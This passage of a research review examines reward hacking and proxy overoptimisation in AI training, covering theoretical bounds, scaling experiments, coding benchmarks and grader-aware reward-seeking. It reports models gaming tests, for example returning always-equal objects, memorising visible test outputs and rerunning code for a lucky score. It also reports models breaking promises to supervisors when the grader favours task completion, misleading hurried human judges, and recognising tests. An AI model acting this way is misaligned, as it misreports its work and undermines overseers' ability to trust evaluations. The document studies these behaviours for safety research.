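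A better learning algorithm can't remove the problem in general. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every method of learning from such data, some true reward that fits the assumptions forces a regret of the order of

√(C × ε) + R × √(C × log F / N).

Here C again measures coverage, ε is the error in the best available proxy, R is the largest possible reward, F is the number of candidate proxies and N is the amount of data. More data shrinks only the second term. If ε stays fixed while the new policy moves further from the data, the possible regret keeps growing.

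Staying close to the tested policy isn't always safe either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with a handful of possible outputs and two proxies, each with a largest error of 0.9. One proxy overrates outputs that are rare at first. Selecting for its score raises the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as selection concentrates on a single overrated output. A restricted family of policies, with only one adjustable setting, avoids most of that fall and ends at 0.60. The other proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common. With that proxy, the same restricted family reaches a proxy score of 0.87 but a true reward of only 0.04. Limiting how far a policy can move therefore protects against errors on rare outputs but not on common ones, though a sample from the tested policy can reveal an error on a common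 output.

### Stopping before the true outcome falls

If the true outcome rises at first and falls later, a developer could try to stop training before the fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the fall by treating each policy as a point in a many-sided solid. The point's coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The proxy and the true outcome are two directions in that space, separated by an angle θ. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction, which also improves the true outcome as long as θ is below 90 degrees. Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid, because no probability can fall below zero. It then has to move along that face, and the direction that raises the proxy fastest there may lower the true outcome.

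This led them to a rule that stops optimisation when a step's gain in the proxy, divided by the distance the point moved, falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's direction. As with the correlation bound, the step's angle to the proxy plus the proxy's angle to the true outcome must stay below 90 degrees. However, the correlation weights errors by how often the tested policy makes the relevant choice, while θ covers everything that any policy could do. The rule therefore still works for behaviour that the tested policy never showed, but only if the developer knows how wrong the proxy could be about such behaviour.

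Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 situations. The true outcome rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments without the rule, and in none with the rule and the correct angle. But the rule often stopped training too early, which lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the developer underestimates the angle, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

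### Which assumptions can developers check?

Developers can measure the rise in the proxy score directly and estimate the correlation under the tested policy by labelling a random sample of its outputs. Proving a very high correlation is harder, because human labels are noisy. If two graders' ratings correlate at 0.8, even a perfect proxy would correlate at only about 0.89 with one grader's ratings. That is below the 0.93 required for best-of-100, so the developer would have to average several graders' ratings or correct for the noise. When training their own policies, Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several assumed correlations and kept the one with the best worst-case result, noting that nobody has a principled way to choose it.

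The divergence D is known exactly for best-of-n, but it is much harder to estimate for a newly trained policy because it depends heavily on rare outputs that a sample may not include. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy produces a given behaviour than the old one did. They prove that the part of the network's error due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so making that part ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data. In two of their environments the network detected no unfamiliar behaviour, but they warn that it may have missed rare events.

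D can also be enormous for long outputs, for reasons unrelated to quality. If a new model's choice of each word has a divergence of only 0.05 from the old model's, a 500-word reply has a divergence of 1.05⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or about 40 billion. No realistic correlation could then guarantee an improvement, even if the two models differed only in how they phrased the same advice.

A developer could reduce D by ignoring the wording and comparing only how often the models produce each kind of reply, such as refunds, apologies or technical instructions. The guarantee would then hold only if the proxy's accuracy within each kind of reply stays the same from one model to the next. Developers can test that assumption on past models, but a new capability, such as changing settings on live servers, can still break it.

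## Experiments on optimisation pressure and capability

Developers can rarely measure the divergence, or the proxy's errors on rare outputs, well enough to use these bounds. A more direct approach is to run experiments that keep the proxy fixed, strengthen the system, and measure how the true outcome changes. Researchers have found a fairly regular pattern when they increase optimisation pressure, but conflicting results when they increase capability.

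### The rise and fall of the true reward

Paying people to judge the outputs of many partly optimised policies would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. They used the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

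Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. The gold score then closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly further optimisation cancels them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

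For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly with n. With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or about n = 150, with a gain of 1. It is still 0.95 at n = 1,000, falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000, and returns to zero at about n = 24 million.

Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so their peaks were later and higher. The change was smooth enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak from the reward model's size. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

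Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is strong evidence for it because they had committed to it beforehand. But the sixtyfold increase in n raises d, the scale the formula uses, only from 2.43 to 3.16, so the formula was tested just 30 percent beyond the earlier data on that scale.

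The formula describes averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. At n = 30,000, the chosen answer was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is itself only a reward model, and it scored the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want.

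To use the formula, a developer needs some measurements of the true outcome to estimate α and β. The proxy score can't replace these measurements because it keeps rising after the gold score has peaked. A developer also can't carry a safe KL limit from one method to another, since reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

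### Later evidence about pressure

Researchers have since seen the true outcome rise and then fall with quite different proxies. Raychev and colleagues saw this with AI judges that reason before giving a verdict. Çağatan and Zhao note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) that similar behaviour occurs with methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train on preferences without a separate reward model.

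Training against a test suite can also raise the proxy score while the true outcome gets worse. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters on competition problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and a complete set as the true outcome. The proxy tests had three loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that evaluates as equal to any answer. During training, the pass rate on the proxy tests rose to 86 percent, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent.

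The timing of the fall is a problem for extrapolation. Beigi and colleagues counted an output as a hack if it scored at least 80 percent on the proxy tests but under 10 percent on the complete ones. The share of hacks stayed above a quarter only from about step 164, and then approached 65 percent. Measurements up to the peak would therefore have contained little evidence about the hacking that later became dominant. Gao and colleagues had warned that their formulas might break down for models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which their own models were too weak to do.

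The benefit of a larger reward model is also less dependable than the smooth curves suggest. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one good and one designed to exploit the reward model. On average they scored the good response higher in 68 to 84 percent of pairs, but the largest model did worse than several much smaller ones in most categories. One 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher only 21 percent of the time when the exploit was to remove hedging. Gao and colleagues varied size while keeping the architecture and the source of training data the same, whereas these eight models come from different developers. Size probably still helps when everything else is equal, but it isn't enough to compare reward models that were built differently.

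Optimisation pressure can also come from searching over many versions of a program, without training the model. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agents could see and run the first set, which checked features one at a time. The second set was hidden and checked combinations of the same features. In one task, writing a C compiler, a search program repeatedly asked the agent to improve the version with the best visible score. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search selected a later version, a table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The agent's capability did not increase during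 the search.

Across the benchmark, longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and they often widened it in the worst tenth of runs. The effect depended on the combination of agent and search method, so no single curve describes how the gap changes with search length.

### Larger policies with the same reward model

Gao and colleagues also compared their policy with a 6-billion-parameter policy, using the same proxy reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They saw similar results with a much larger proxy.

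If this held generally, a developer could measure how the gap grows with optimisation on a small policy and apply the result to a large one. But Gao and colleagues stress that they compared only two sizes, a factor of five apart, and that trends might appear over a wider range. The policies also produced only short written answers, which the proxy reward model scored, so neither could edit tests or take other actions that would open up a new kind of exploit.

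*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) varied network size much more widely. It trained agents from scratch in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game, using nine flawed proxies in total. Depending on the simulation, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size.

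One of the four was the blocked on-ramp that Laidlaw and colleagues later studied. The proxy was average speed. Small networks let a car join the highway even though this briefly slowed the cars behind it, but larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call such a change in strategy a *phase transition*. A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of it.

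A correlation check would have caught this case, since speed and the true reward were negatively correlated. In most other cases the correlation was positive, even under the policies that lowered the true reward. The check was still somewhat useful, because pairs of proxy and true rewards with a very high correlation did not show reward hacking.

Some of the five failures depend on the researchers' choice of true reward. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both infections and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included the political cost of acting before the danger was visible. In the insulin simulation, larger networks made patients safer but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost to a poorer patient. These results show that a capable agent will sacrifice whatever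 the proxy leaves out, but this was not always clearly harmful.

In the Atari experiments, capability and optimisation pressure had different effects. With a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training lowered the true reward but larger networks did not. A developer who had tested only the effect of network size would have judged this proxy safe.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how differently they behaved from a smaller, trusted one. Each detector did little better than chance on at least one proxy. A phase transition is therefore hard to predict from smaller networks, and can be hard to spot afterwards without measuring the true reward.

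### Language models trained on flawed rewards

Three studies from 2026 trained language models of several sizes from one family on the same flawed reward. They found three different trends.

Çağatan and Zhao used simple, existing grid games designed to test the safety of learning agents. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward and tracked a hidden reward that reflected the real goal. In one game, a short path crosses a tile that the visible reward penalises only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always penalises it. The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models learned the short path, and their hidden reward stayed near zero. The better runs of the 7-billion-parameter model ended at about 25 points of visible reward and 10 of hidden reward, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. The larger model scored higher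 on both rewards, but the gap between them was still about 15 points.

In a second game, a boat earns points for crossing arrows on a circular track, but the real goal is to complete laps. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to move back and forth over one arrow. They earned about 22 visible points and almost no hidden reward, although a policy that completed laps could earn about 50 hidden points. Çağatan and Zhao ran few repetitions and had to stop the largest model's training on these two games before it had stabilised.

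Beigi and colleagues found that hacking increased steeply with model size. They trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 coding model on tests with the same loopholes and compared three of them under the same training budget. By the end, 8 percent of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs were hacks, compared with 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. They also showed each model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it might pass despite being wrong. The smallest model clearly addressed all three points for 10 percent of the solutions, and the larger ones for 62 and 78 percent.

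Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold in scale. The data fit that description, but three model sizes can't distinguish a threshold from a smooth rise. The smallest model may also have been slower to learn. In the 14-billion-parameter run, frequent hacking took 164 steps to appear, so a small model trained for the same number of steps might have been at an earlier stage.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, saw the opposite trend. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One proxy ignored whether the answer was right and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model from the same family judged the results. The share of outputs it classed as reward hacking fell steadily with the trained model's size:

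| Parameters | Outputs classed as hacking |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 percent |
| 4 billion | 33.2 percent |
| 8 billion | 19.1 percent |
| 32 billion | 18.3 percent |

Even so, the judge rated 54.9 percent of the largest model's answers as worse than the model's answers before reinforcement learning. Training on this proxy did harm at every size, but less harm to larger models. A better proxy, which also compared responses with a reference answer, raised average quality at all four sizes. At 32 billion parameters, it reduced hacking to 11.9 percent, but 26.4 percent of answers still got worse.

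The ranking of training algorithms could change with model size. In a stress test that rewarded only one exact refusal phrase, the DAPO algorithm produced hacking in 67.2 percent of outputs at 2 billion parameters, far more than GRPO. At 8 billion, DAPO's rate was 45.5 percent, about the same as GRPO's. A developer who chose GRPO for a large model because it produced less hacking on a small one would not have gotten the expected benefit.

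### Finished models on coding tasks

Most evidence about the strongest models comes from testing finished systems. In SpecBench, nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, passed more of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was therefore smaller for more capable models, although even the strongest had one.

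Longer tasks had the opposite effect, widening the gap. The tasks ranged from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length was only a rough guide to the size of the gap, since the fitted line had an R² of 0.21.

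Task difficulty also matters when researchers count cheating directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games that reveal whether a player has cheated. For most models and games, cheating became more common as the games got harder. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not stop it.

Rogero (2026) reviewed the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, and called the results mixed. More capable models generally cheated more often in ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written instructions, except among Anthropic's Claude models. The coding company Cursor found the same general pattern, except among OpenAI's GPT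 models. Cursor also had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard software benchmark. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63 percent of the successful attempts.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reported some of the highest rates of cheating. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rogero quotes the report's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

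The cheating was frequent enough to make the model's capability hard to measure. METR expresses capability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is outside the range that METR considers reliable. Researchers therefore have to decide how to treat cheating before they can plot this model's cheating against its capability.

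Developers also describe reward hacking in *system cards*, the reports they publish about new models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes exploits that had not appeared in earlier models. In one, the model reran the same code until random variation produced a good measurement. The model's own notes included the plan "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". This was in effect best-of-n on the noise in its score. *Reward Hacking* gives no rates, so it is evidence that new exploits appear with new models but not that cheating has become more common.

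### Why the results conflict

The table sets out how the main studies differ.

| Study | Range of capability | Did the researchers train the policy on the proxy? | One model family? | With greater capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | The gap hardly changed |
| Pan and colleagues | 100- to 10,000-fold | Yes | Yes, within each simulation | True reward fell for five of nine proxies |
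| Çağatan and Zhao | 1.5 to 14 billion | Yes | Yes | The gap persisted |
| Beigi and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion | Yes | Yes | Hacking rose |
| Yao and colleagues | 2 to 32 billion | Yes | Yes | Hacking fell |
| Zhao and colleagues | Finished models, ranked by MMLU score | No | No | The gap shrank |

The studies conflict partly because of what they measure. An agent can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because it cheated, or because it tried honestly and couldn't make the features work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two pass rates a reward hacking gap, but they found few deliberate exploits when they examined the programs. Most failures resembled a database whose commands each worked alone but failed in combination. Showing the agents harder tests cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task, widened it by 25 points on the compiler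 task, and changed it little on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the combinations in those other tasks were simply hard to build.

Suppose a weak agent has a gap of 30 points, 29 from honest mistakes and 1 from cheating, while a stronger agent has a gap of 12 points, 6 from each. The gap has shrunk by more than half, but cheating has increased sixfold. This hypothetical example shows how the results of SpecBench and ImpossibleBench could both be right. ImpossibleBench is designed so that an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. Both causes count equally for a developer who wants to know the true outcome today, but not for one predicting how the next model will do, because honest mistakes should become rarer as capability grows and cheating may not.

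Researchers could easily confuse the two in the grid games. In one game, the visible and hidden rewards were identical, so there was nothing to exploit. Smaller models still learned to walk into water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal, so their low hidden reward was not proof of gaming. In another game, a large Qwen3 model earned a high hidden reward for allowing itself to be switched off. This was not proof of good intentions, because its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an item to collect.

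The opposite trends in Beigi's and Yao's studies need another explanation, because both studies trained the models on the proxy and each stayed within one model family. A likely explanation is that the exploits required different levels of skill. In Yao's study, the exploit was refusing to answer, which even the smallest model could do, and larger models were better able to do the real task. In Beigi's study, the exploit was returning an object that compares equal to everything, which takes some knowledge of programming that a 1.5-billion-parameter model may lack. On this account, hacking is rare when a model can't find the exploit, common once it can, and perhaps less common again when the honest solution becomes easy. Nobody has tested the whole sequence with one proxy and one family of models.

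Comparisons between finished models are also hard to interpret because stronger models have usually had more reinforcement learning as well as more parameters. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models in the grid games scored near the minimum on both rewards and did not have the gap that training later produced. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which reinforcement learning after initial training raised the exploit rate from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. If a newer model cheats more, the cause may be how its developer trained it. Differences in training would also help explain why Claude models are the exception in one comparison and GPT models in another.

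Most benchmarks give every model the same tasks, but developers give stronger models harder work. Rogero reports that in Thaman's benchmark, models that did not cheat on standard tasks could start cheating on harder versions. Suppose an upgrade reduces the gap by 10 points on a fixed set of tasks, and the company then assigns the new agent projects ten times as long. If SpecBench's figure applied, the longer projects would add about 27 points to the 90th percentile of the gap, more than cancelling the improvement.

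### How far the trends extend

Extrapolation is best supported when a developer applies more pressure to the same policy, with the same proxy and optimisation method. Gao and colleagues' advance prediction justifies extending a fitted curve by perhaps 30 percent in d, as long as no new exploit appears. Extending it much further is risky even if none appears, because early data are a poor guide to where the peak lies. For example, the curves for a proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.25 and another with α = 0.9 and β = 0.15 never differ by more than 0.025 up to best-of-6, a gap a developer would struggle to detect. Yet the first peaks at about n = 150 and the second at about n = 22,000. To locate the peak, a developer has to measure the true outcome at enough pressure for the curve to bend clearly.

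Even the direction of the trend with policy size depends on the proxy and on which exploits the policy can find. Gao and colleagues' result supports trusting a proxy across a fivefold increase in size for policies that write short answers and are too weak to manipulate their reward model. The later studies cover increases of about 9 to 16 times, but they disagree, so none of them provides a rate that a developer could apply to a different proxy. The abrupt falls that Pan and colleagues found also suggest that a flat trend is weak evidence that the next size will be safe, because two sizes on the same side of a transition can give nearly identical results.

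In SpecBench, the gap rises consistently with task length over a seventyfold range of code size, but it varies too much between projects for the trend to predict the gap on a particular one. The trend also can't continue in a straight line, because the largest gaps have already reached 100 points.

Fixes for reward hacking may not carry over to larger models either. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied a method that trains a model to agree with its own answers, using models that already had bad habits. The method reduced reward hacking in 58 percent of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the runs on models with 70 billion, where the average rate of hacking rose by 23 percentage points. The larger models had only ten runs for each bad habit, but the reversal is large enough that a developer would need to retest such a fix after scaling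 up.

Short-range warnings within a single training run look more promising. Beigi and colleagues compared model checkpoints that were hacking less than 5 percent of the time. Those that could readily explain how the fixed set of cheating solutions would pass had an average hacking rate of 37 percent 20 steps later. This ability typically passed its warning level about 40 steps before hacking became frequent. The warning relied on known exploits, so it might miss a loophole that the developers had not thought of.

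## Policies that adapt to the grader

Beigi and colleagues could forecast hacking because their models had learned what the tests checked before they began to exploit the tests often. A drug can't learn what a test checks, so the CAST investigators could at least assume that recording extra heartbeats did not change how those heartbeats related to survival. Developers can't assume that grading a capable policy leaves the relationship between its score and the intended goal unchanged.

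Such a policy may learn to represent its grader and adapt its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model's "beliefs" about its grader here means information that affects what the model does, which does not require the model to be conscious.

### Why a weak policy's record can mislead

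Suppose a coding agent does a task properly with probability a when it takes the task to be graded, and with probability b when it doesn't. It takes a share t of test tasks to be graded, and a share u of real tasks. Then

success rate in tests − success rate in real use = (t − u) × (a − b).

The difference is zero if the agent works equally well whether or not it is being tested, but also if it can't tell tests from real work.

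In a hypothetical example, a weak agent treats every task as graded and properly completes 99 percent of them, both in tests and in real use. Its successor treats 95 percent of test tasks as graded, but only 15 percent of real ones. It properly completes 99 percent of the tasks it treats as graded and 60 percent of the rest. Its overall rate is therefore 97 percent in tests, two points below the weak agent's, but 66 percent in real use, 33 points below.

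The weak agent may have had the same tendency to do poor work when nobody was grading. It never showed this tendency because it never judged a task to be ungraded, so no number of tests on it could have revealed b. Its good record was due to its inability to recognize ungraded tasks, which its successor could recognize.

### Wrong answers that people accept

The simplest form of adaptation requires no knowledge of the grader. If people tend to accept wrong answers that sound right, training on their approval can make such answers more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this in models with about 7 billion parameters. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

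For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest unit tests, chosen because people in a pilot study usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. By the usual standard of agreement on single outputs, this reward was almost as good as a second person, since its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59 and the correlation between two people's verdicts was 0.63.

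After training, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. They saw outputs from before and after training but did not know which were which.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
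|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward fitted to the task | 6.0 points | 42.9 and 58.5 percent | 41.0 and 65.1 percent |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8 and 48.2 percent | 46.7 and 70.2 percent |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3 and 45.7 percent | 29.6 and 47.9 percent |

Approval rose, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, people who had to pick one of two answers did worse than chance. The human judges' specificity, the share of bad outputs they rejected, fell by 18 to 24 percentage points. In the earlier example, where persuasive answers misled a judge, a fall of only five points was enough to produce a measured gain without a real one.

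The judges remained careful, spending slightly longer on the programs written after training and writing slightly more tests for them. Those programs were harder to read and often passed people's tests, which the model had never seen. A model trained by reinforcement learning on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning itself was not the cause.

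Three minutes is little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so the experiment's results apply to hurried judges. The correct answers came from people without a time limit. But developers often depend on hurried judges, and a developer who had checked these models with more such judges would have seen what looked like an improvement.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had identified flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the models in this experiment, whose misbehaviour came from ordinary training.

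### What a policy learns about its grader

More recent studies look at what the policy learns. Beigi and colleagues compared checkpoints of their coding model on the same problem. At step 20, the model solved it legitimately. At step 40, it used a loophole in the tests, apparently treating its answer as correct. At step 80, it used the loophole but expressed doubt, and by step 140 it wrote that its answer was not a solution but would pass the tests. The last three answers all passed the proxy tests and failed the complete ones, so the scores did not show whether the model had made a mistake or exploited the tests deliberately.

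After Beigi and colleagues closed some loopholes in the grader, their models moved to the ones that remained. When they switched the reward to the complete tests, cheating fell, but the model could still explain how to exploit the faulty tests, and it quickly went back to cheating once those tests returned. A low rate of cheating under a good grader is therefore weak evidence about behaviour under a flawed one. Wang and colleagues describe a more general version of the problem, in which repeated rounds of adjustment leave the policy and its evaluator with shared blind spots.

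Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, set out to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Ordinary tests can't do this, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the two agree. The researchers therefore made them disagree:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
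2. They wrote a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

If the copies differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model sides with the grader. Giving the information in training instead of the prompt makes it harder for the model to recognise the experiment as a test. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, each trained to please a different authority. It identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

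They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. Conflicts between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed the model's behaviour much less.

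A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could not complete the task without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Broken promises when it supposedly rewards finishing the task |
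|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24 percent | 40 percent |
| Late in training | 9 percent | 87 percent |

When the model believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one, but when it believed the opposite, the late checkpoint was far less honest. A developer who tested only under the first belief would have ranked the late checkpoint higher. Changing the belief shifted the early checkpoint's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late one's by 78, so a developer who measured this sensitivity early in training would have greatly underestimated it for the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint also shifted more than the early one in a second scenario, which tempted the model to falsify records.

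These results come from checkpoints without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would have behaved. On 4 December 2026, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear when the experiment was repeated on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. This was one person's course project, but it is a useful test because anyone can inspect the model. The results may differ because o3 had much more reinforcement learning, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

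The effect of training a model to cheat also differed greatly between models. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### Which strategies training favours

To predict whether a stronger policy will be a reward-seeker, developers need to know which behaviours training makes more common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a method from population genetics. It considers training with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt. If a share p of outputs shows some behaviour, the behaviour's log-odds rise in each batch by roughly

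2 × k × g × p × (1 − p),

where g is the average reward advantage of outputs with the behaviour over outputs without it, and k is a constant of the training recipe. The report's researchers found that combining p with the reward advantage predicted the outcome of training better than p alone.

The formula implies that a rare behaviour spreads very slowly at first, because training can reinforce it only when it occurs. Suppose g stays constant while a behaviour grows from 0.1 percent of outputs to 50 percent. About 89 percent of the training time passes before the behaviour reaches even 1 percent, and almost 99 percent passes before it reaches 10 percent. A developer who checked the model halfway through would find the behaviour in about one output in 500. This may partly explain why hacking became frequent so late in the coding experiment.

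Training can't spread a behaviour that the policy never produces (p = 0). *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms this in a small simulation where reward depended on the quality of an action. Traits that tended to accompany high quality became more common, but only if some available action already displayed them. A weak policy that never reasons about its grader can therefore go through a lot of training without becoming a reward-seeker, whereas training can reinforce that reasoning in a stronger policy that does it once in a thousand outputs.

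Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why traits spread. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a trick earns an advantage of 1 in a single environment, while attending to the grader earns 0.5 everywhere. If all training is in that one environment, the trick does better. If the same amount of training is spread evenly over ten environments, the trick's average advantage falls to 0.1, while attending to the grader still earns 0.5.

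Doing what the developers intended also works in many environments, so the prediction doesn't determine which of the two strategies training will produce. But it does weaken a natural proposal to train on so many tasks that no shortcut works on all of them. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker may score as well as a well-intentioned model on every one of those tasks, in which case training would not favor the well-intentioned model.

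### How often models recognise a test

Models sometimes write about graders in their reasoning without any prompting. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints did so in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. The two checkpoints hardly differ in these rates, although they differed greatly in the honesty experiment. Counting mentions of the grader may therefore miss a change in how much the model's behaviour depends on the grader.

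Models also sometimes recognise that they are being graded without saying so in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, which suggests it had been using the representation.

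Tests of reward-seeking can also fail when the model recognizes them as tests. When researchers described the conflict between grader and user in the prompt, gpt-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. A developer could have mistaken that behavior for loyalty to users.

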